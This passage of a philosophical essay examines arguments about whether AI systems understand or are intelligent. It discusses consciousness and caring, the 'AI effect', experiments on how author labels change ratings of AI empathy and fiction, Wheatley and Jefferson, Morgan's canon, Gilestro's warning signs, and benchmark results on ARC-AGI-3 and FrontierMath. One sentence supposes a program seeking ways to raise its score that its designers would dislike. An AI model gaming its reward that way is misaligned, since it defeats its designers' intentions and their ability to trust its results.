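Cappelen and Dever have a fair point against critics who offer only a feeling that machines cannot understand. They accept that they must answer any substantial argument against understanding before they can use the reversal. They can also look for evidence that does not assume the conclusion, such as how Claude answers new questions and whether it corrects its mistakes. But if this evidence shows that Claude understands, it does so directly, and the reversal adds little.

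### Testing consciousness and caring on people

People can do a good deal without being conscious of it. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) described a man known as TN, who was blind because strokes had destroyed the parts of his brain that normally make sight possible. Yet he walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any, and was not aware of having avoided anything.

The evidence for unconscious reasoning is weaker. Asael Sklar and colleagues (2012) showed people sums such as 9 − 3 − 4 in one eye while patterns flashing in the other kept them from consciously seeing the sums. Participants were then slightly quicker to read out the right answer, but researchers who later reanalysed the results questioned the finding. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that the solution to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he was not thinking about mathematics.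 But he had worked hard on the problem beforehand, and he could check the idea consciously afterwards.

These cases count against the claim that every exercise of an ability must be conscious. They do not show that something with no consciousness at all could have the ability, because TN and Poincaré were both conscious people. Patients like TN also seldom use what they cannot consciously see unless prompted. Perhaps consciousness helps people use information freely, in which case its absence would be evidence of a limitation. We can test whether a machine has that limitation.

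When Ana is in dreamless sleep, she presumably isn't conscious of anything or worried about anything. She still has the general ability to explain the tides, and an infection would still be bad for her. A critic who requires consciousness must therefore mean the capacity for it, not consciousness at the time.

A person can also feel something without caring about it. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say that a pinprick hurts but do not mind it, and may even smile. They can still talk and act, but they also care about other things, so they don't prove that somebody could act without caring at all. They do show that "conscious or cares" combines two conditions that critics should keep separate. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* examines what an experience needs, besides being conscious, to feel good or bad. His first suggestion is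 that it represents something as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. If that is right, something might be conscious without anything ever feeling bad to it.

Indifference to a particular task is common. A bored clerk may add up a column of figures correctly without caring whether the total is right. Haugeland could answer that the clerk cares about something, if only about going home. Some patients of the French neurologist Dominique Laplane came much closer to caring about nothing. After damage deep in the brain, they could sit for hours without doing anything, and said that their minds were empty. Yet they did the tasks they were given, and several scored normally on intelligence tests. Their condition was serious, and they had largely lost the power to start things for themselves. A critic may say that a chatbot is no agent because it waits for someone to ask it something. These patients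 are a reason to distinguish that complaint from the claim that the chatbot cannot do what it is asked.

The same distinction applies to consciousness. The claim that a program feels nothing and the claim that it cannot work out an answer need separate evidence. Whether a program will look for ways to raise its score, including ways its designers would dislike, depends on what it has learnt and what it can do. Being sure that it feels nothing is not, by itself, a reason to expect it to stop looking. Likewise, if a program can beat every human at chess, that gives us no reason to think it would mind losing.

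## Ability defined as what only humans can do

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that such programs would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. This suggested that playing chess well takes less general intelligence than Hofstadter had supposed.

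A less charitable explanation for such conclusions is that people stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it, which AI researchers call the *AI effect*. Gilestro credits the writer Pamela McCorduck and the computer scientist Larry Tesler with describing it, and quotes Tesler as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler said he had actually described intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

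The maxim has absurd results if it is taken as a definition. Kasparov's chess would have shown intelligence until 11 May 1997, when he lost the match to Deep Blue, and not afterwards, although he played no differently. A child who works out 7 + 5 would be using no intelligence, because a calculator can do the same sum. Whether someone has an ability cannot depend on what a machine can do. Few people would defend the definition openly, but a critic relies on it if their only reason to stop using a word such as "intelligent" is that a machine now meets the old standard for it.

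### What people call essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes how people think of themselves. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they listed 20 human attributes, ten of which AI also has to some degree, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. When 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each, they rated humans higher on all 20, slightly for the shared attributes and by much more for the distinctive ones.

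About 800 other people then read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin ran five studies with 5,111 participants in all, and found that merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect.

Santoro and Monin also called this the AI effect, but it differs from the one Tesler described. They had expected people to downgrade the shared attributes as well, but readers who learnt that machines were getting better at logic still thought logic was just as central to human nature. The ratings also concerned what makes someone human, not whether a machine can reason, so somebody could decide that love matters more than they had thought and still accept that a machine reasons well.

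Machines can also change people's views in the opposite direction. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines have social and emotional skills, people credit them with a humanlike mind and then judge real people, such as employees, to be less human. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop changing their idea of humanity.

### The same words with a different label

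Other experiments look for a double standard more directly by giving people identical text and changing only what they believe about its author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some labelled as written by a human. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, but their ratings fell if they suspected that the human had used AI.

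*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) varied the real author as well as the label. It used 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one answer and rated its empathy from 1 to 5. The average ratings were as follows.

| | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
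|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's answers scored about 1.0 points higher than the physicians', and labeling an answer as a physician's added about 0.3 points. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.60 for the real author and 0.17 for the label. Both values are large, but the analysis seems to have used average ratings for each question, which inflates them by removing much of the disagreement between individual readers.

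The sample may also be skewed. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed their checks, which included remembering the stated author. Of these, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the researchers assigned the labels equally, they excluded many more people from the chatbot groups, and those who remained may have been unusual.

The evidence on fiction is mixed. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Readers consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped with it. The University of Michigan's Ross School of Business gives the average fall as 6.2 per cent.

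But Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that the author label had no reliable effect on how 254 readers rated two very short stories, both by Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author given. The label explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. It had a far larger effect on how much effort readers thought the story had taken. Those who thought a human had written it typically guessed 148 minutes, while those who thought Claude had written it guessed 6.

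These results are compatible. A 6.2 per cent fall from 4.72 would be about 0.3 points. Given how much the readers disagreed, Todasco and Cesare would have needed roughly 370 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, but the two relevant groups had 77 and 83.

A label effect shows that people's beliefs about an author influence their ratings, since nothing else differs, but it does not show that those people are prejudiced. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the reader and sharing their feelings. "I feel for you" may be true if a friend writes it and false if a program does, so a reader who gives the program a lower rating may be judging whether the words are true. Similarly, readers who cannot check a medical answer have some reason to consider who gave it.

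A label effect also doesn't show how good the machine's work is, as Raj told PsyPost about the fiction experiments. People may care about things besides quality. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to evaluate public health slogans. The slogans were identical, but people found the task less meaningful if they thought AI had written them.

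Anyone who judges a machine's competence by reading its work should rate the work before learning who wrote it. Otherwise they cannot tell how much of their verdict comes from the label. Once they know the author, they can still say that a machine's sympathy is worth less to them than a friend's, but that is a judgement about sympathy and not about how well the machine writes.

### Phillis Wheatley's examiners

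Some people have had to prove abilities they had already demonstrated. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. According to Gilestro, Boston printers refused to publish her in 1772 because they did not believe an African woman could have written the poems. Her book appeared in London the next year with a statement in which eighteen prominent men of Boston, including the governor and John Hancock, vouched that she was the author. Gilestro says these men questioned her themselves, but they wrote only that some of "the best Judges" had examined her, and historians disagree about whether the eighteen ever met to do so.

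The demand that Wheatley prove she had written her poems was unfair, because white poets faced nothing similar. But evidence could at least settle whether she or somebody else had written them, and questioning her about the poems was a way to find out.

Thomas Jefferson's verdict in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) was harder to answer: "Religion, indeed, has produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet." Gilestro reads this as conceding that the poems are good while denying that Wheatley is a poet, which would make it a deflationary denial. That reading is doubtful, because Jefferson went on to call the poems "below the dignity of criticism" and may have meant only that they were bad.

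Even so, he gave no reason for dismissing her that anyone could check. He did not point to a weak line or explain why her lines were worse than those of white poets who wrote religious verse in the same style. Wheatley was an obvious counterexample to his argument, in the same chapter, that Black people were inferior to white people in reason and imagination.

Gilestro stresses that he is comparing forms of argument, not the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything that happens to machines. The cases also differ because Jefferson already had overwhelming evidence that Wheatley had a human mind, while nobody has such evidence about a chatbot. Her case shows how someone can protect a denial from evidence, but it doesn't show that people who doubt machines are doing so.

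### Killjoy explanations of animals

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for interpreting animal behavior, now known as *Morgan's canon*. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it equally well. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony had first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then taken weeks to become good at it. Morgan had watched him learn, but a visitor who saw only the finished skill might have thought that Tony understood latches.

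Daniel Dennett later called such explanations *killjoy* because they replace an exciting account of an animal's behaviour with a dull one. The dull account is sometimes right, as it was for Clever Hans.

The Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal thought many scientists had gone too far. He used the word *anthropodenial* for rejecting in advance the idea that animals have humanlike mental traits. If two related species act alike in similar circumstances, he argued, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. Morgan and de Waal both appealed to simplicity, but Morgan wanted the simplest process inside the animal, while de Waal wanted one explanation for both related species instead of two separate ones.

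De Waal's argument works well for chimpanzees because they share a fairly recent ancestor with us, but it doesn't apply to language models, which share none. Gilestro says that if behaviour is evidence of intelligence in animals with very different brains, it should also be evidence in machines. He is right, but that conclusion needs a different argument from de Waal's.

Bees are a better precedent, because the evidence for their abilities comes more from experiments than from kinship. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a trained bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When the watching bees were alone, they rolled whichever ball was closest to the target rather than the one the trained bee had moved. This is evidence against the killjoy explanation that they simply copied what they saw. Gilestro, whose own laboratory studies insect cognition, complains that sceptics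 met each such finding with another dismissal.

Sometimes a new dismissal is justified, however. In 2002, researchers reported that a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food. She appeared to have invented a solution to a new problem. In 2016, another team found that wild crows of the same species bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been using a familiar technique on an unfamiliar material. This revised explanation was based on new evidence about crows and didn't require assuming that they are incapable of insight.

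As Buckner points out, comparative psychologists have worked hard to avoid false positives, which credit animals with abilities they lack, and have only recently begun to worry about false negatives. Morgan's canon makes false positives less likely but false negatives more likely. Which error is worse depends on the case, so the canon cannot be a general rule for finding the truth about animals or machines. Morgan himself later allowed explaining behavior by a higher faculty if there was independent evidence that the animal had it.

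### Five warning signs

Gilestro argues that the doubts about Wheatley, animals and language models can share a pattern, which he calls the *mimicry trap*. An observer assumes in advance that a certain kind of being lacks an ability. When the being does something that would be evidence of the ability in anyone else, the observer calls it imitation. Gilestro's abstract lists five signs that an argument has this fault, and the table rephrases each as a question.

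| Warning sign | Question for the critic |
|---|---|
| No falsifier | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Unequal standards | Would you apply this standard to people? |
| Shifting criteria | Did you accept this test until a machine passed it? |
| Dismissal by mechanism | Are you objecting to how the machine works rather than to what it can do? |
| Missing essence | Does the quality you say is missing make any difference that someone could observe? |

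Gilestro treats either the first or the last sign as enough to reject an argument. The other three count only if a critic uses them wholesale, since a single objection about mechanism or a single change of test may be sound.

Gilestro mainly criticizes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote in 2023 that language models process texts very successfully while "lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, intelligence requires working with meanings, language models work only with the form of texts, and so they lack intelligence. He objects that once someone accepts both premises, nothing a model does can count against the conclusion, but that is true of every valid argument. The more serious objection is that Floridi does not say what would count against the premise that models work only with form. Gilestro would withdraw his objection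 if Floridi described something a model could do, or something researchers could find inside it, that would show it was working with meanings.

Applying the five signs to a text that Gilestro did not choose tests them more fairly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let people choose between a reply from a human and one from AI. People preferred human replies, but when they chose AI they rated its replies more highly, knowing where the replies came from. In the introduction, the researchers write that AI has no emotional experience, so it cannot share someone's feelings or truly want to relieve their suffering. They conclude, in a deflationary denial, that AI's expressions of empathy are "in reality, fake".

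Two of the signs are absent here, since Wenger and colleagues do not dismiss AI because of its mechanism and did not change their idea of empathy when AI did well. They divide empathy, as psychologists commonly do, into sharing an experience, understanding what someone thinks or feels, and being concerned for them.

Wenger and colleagues do not say what evidence would show that a machine had feelings, and feelings are hard to observe, so their text shows both of the signs that Gilestro treats as decisive. Yet this part of their denial seems reasonable, because empathy is usually understood to include feeling. Someone who said that a machine's correct sums lacked true arithmetic would be adding an unobservable quality to save a verdict, but Wenger and colleagues did not do this. Gilestro restricts his argument to intelligence and takes no position on consciousness, so he need not disagree.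 But this restriction means that we cannot use the five signs alone to tell a good denial from a bad one, because we also have to know which ability is in question.

Wenger and colleagues seem to hold humans and AI to different standards. In the first study, five students wrote the human replies in advance, for imaginary people in invented situations, and a participant who chose "human" received one of these at random. The student had never heard of the participant and could not have been sharing that person's feelings. By the standard the researchers apply to AI, the students' messages were not real empathy for the participant either. The researchers could answer that students are at least capable of empathy, but that would not show that the messages expressed real empathy for the participant.

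The argument also does not fully support the word "fake". A lack of feeling rules out sharing an experience and perhaps being concerned, but it does not obviously rule out understanding what someone is thinking, one of the three parts, which researchers can test separately.

### When it is right to change the test

Critics are sometimes right to change a test after a machine passes it, though they are often accused of moving the goalposts. Hofstadter had treated winning at chess as a sign of general intelligence, the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem. After Deep Blue's victory, a sensible person could keep the same concept of intelligence and conclude that chess was a poor sign of it.

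Revising the *concept* is a bigger step, for example by saying that general intelligence now requires a childhood or a living body. Such changes can also be justified, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish. Their reasons applied to every animal, and the new classification explained more than the old one. But a new concept of intelligence doesn't explain anything if all it does is exclude machines.

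A test can also fail because of *contamination*, meaning that the questions or their answers were in the model's training data. Gilestro accepts that researchers should check for this, for example by using new questions. He objects only to critics who use training data to dismiss every result. By that rule, nobody who had been to school could show any ability in mathematics.

Three criteria help to separate honest revision from the AI effect:

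- The critic states the new standard *before the next result*. Flaws often come to light only after someone has passed a test, so it would be unreasonable to demand that critics foresee them all. But they can say what the replacement is before any machine has tried it.
- The standard *applies to people too*. If most people would fail it, failing cannot show that a machine lacks an ability that most people have.
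- The standard *predicts some failure*. Someone who says that a success was shallow should be able to name a related task on which the machine will do badly.

The first two match conditions that Gilestro sets for any fair criterion. His other condition is that someone could actually run the test and measure the result. Requiring a critic to predict a failure is slightly stricter, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

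The Turing test shows why it matters when an objection was first made. Gilestro cites experiments in which judges could not reliably tell recent models from humans, and complains that people then redescribed the test as a measure of deception or fluency. This complaint is fair against anyone who had accepted the test until then, but not against Ned Block, who had rejected it in 1981.

The third criterion does not suit a denial like Searle's, which predicts no failures and depends on an argument about what understanding is.

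### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Scores on two difficult tests rose from very low to nearly perfect within about fourteen months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the aim. People can solve every environment, though no one person has necessarily solved them all. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent.

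In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the foundation reported two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference is not progress over time. The 62.7 per cent score is the one to compare with other models' scores, because the standard set-up is the same for every company's models.

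The higher score may still be a fair measure of what Astra can do with help. If OpenAI's features only help the model keep track of what it has seen, they are like the paper Ana needs for long multiplication. If they supplied hints about how such games work, they would be more like a sheet with the products already printed on it.

Suppose a critic in March cited the score of 0.5 per cent as evidence that AI cannot learn an unfamiliar game. That claim met all three criteria, and the September scores on either set-up are strong evidence against it. The critic may now say that these games are too small and tidy to show whether a system could learn an unfamiliar job. Revising the sign this way is reasonable if the critic names the kind of job in advance and would accept success at it. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

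FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests advanced mathematics. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score on the 50 problems was about 5 per cent. In June 2026, after addressing errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. Astra solved 42 of them, a score of 97.6 per cent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September that Astra had since solved the last one, which no AI had solved before.

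The two scores come from different sets of problems, so they do not measure the improvement exactly. But Epoch AI revised the problems before Astra's result, and anybody should welcome the revision because its purpose was to correct mistakes, not to stop a machine from passing.

A critic might suspect contamination, since OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. If the critic is right, OpenAI's models should do much worse on problems the company has not seen, but the difference can only be small when the overall score is nearly perfect. Another objection is that FrontierMath asks for answers that a computer can check, not for proofs or interesting questions, which is true but was equally true when the scores were low.

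FrontierMath could never have shown that machines fall short of ordinary people, because nearly everyone would score zero on its hardest tier. Even professional mathematicians would struggle outside their own fields. Both the early low scores and the later high ones are evidence about how well machines do expert mathematics.

### Whether machines have reached the human level

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They rejected several requirements that people would also fail to meet. No human is perfect or an expert in every subject, so general intelligence cannot require either. This parity argument succeeds against a critic who demands perfection.

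It works less well against other demands. An ordinary person who starts a new job gets better at it over months and remembers what went wrong last week. A critic could require the same of a machine, and most people would pass. If the critic sets this requirement before machines can meet it, and predicts that present ones will fail, the requirement meets all three criteria.

Ying and colleagues call a system *human-level* at a task if it is at least as accurate as people, and *human-like* if it also makes similar mistakes and is unsure about similar things. A machine that does arithmetic perfectly is human-level but not human-like, and nobody would want to add human errors to it. Showing that a model reaches its answers in an alien way or makes strange mistakes therefore does not refute a claim about human-level intelligence, unless the mistakes are frequent enough to make the model less accurate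 than people.

Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of claims about AI's abilities, has long argued that neural networks fail in situations unlike those in their training. He has also said what would count against him. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that by 2029 AI would not be able to do more than two of these five things: follow a film, follow a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

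Marcus stated this standard years in advance and used it to predict definite failures. It is also fairer to people than it looks, because although few could write the code or translate the proofs, many could do the other three tasks, which is enough to pass. The standard is higher for a machine without a body, which cannot cook and so would have to follow films and novels and also do one of the two tasks that most people cannot. Marcus could reply that a machine with general intelligence should be able to control a robot, but Chen and colleagues could point out that a paralysed person who cannot cook still has general intelligence.

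The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that in September 2026 Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra had general intelligence. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against a sweeping version of his view, which holds that such systems can do nothing new, but it does not show that Astra could run an unfamiliar kitchen. If Marcus still judges machines by the list he published in 2022, he has not changed his standard, though Chen and colleagues can still argue that it is the wrong one.
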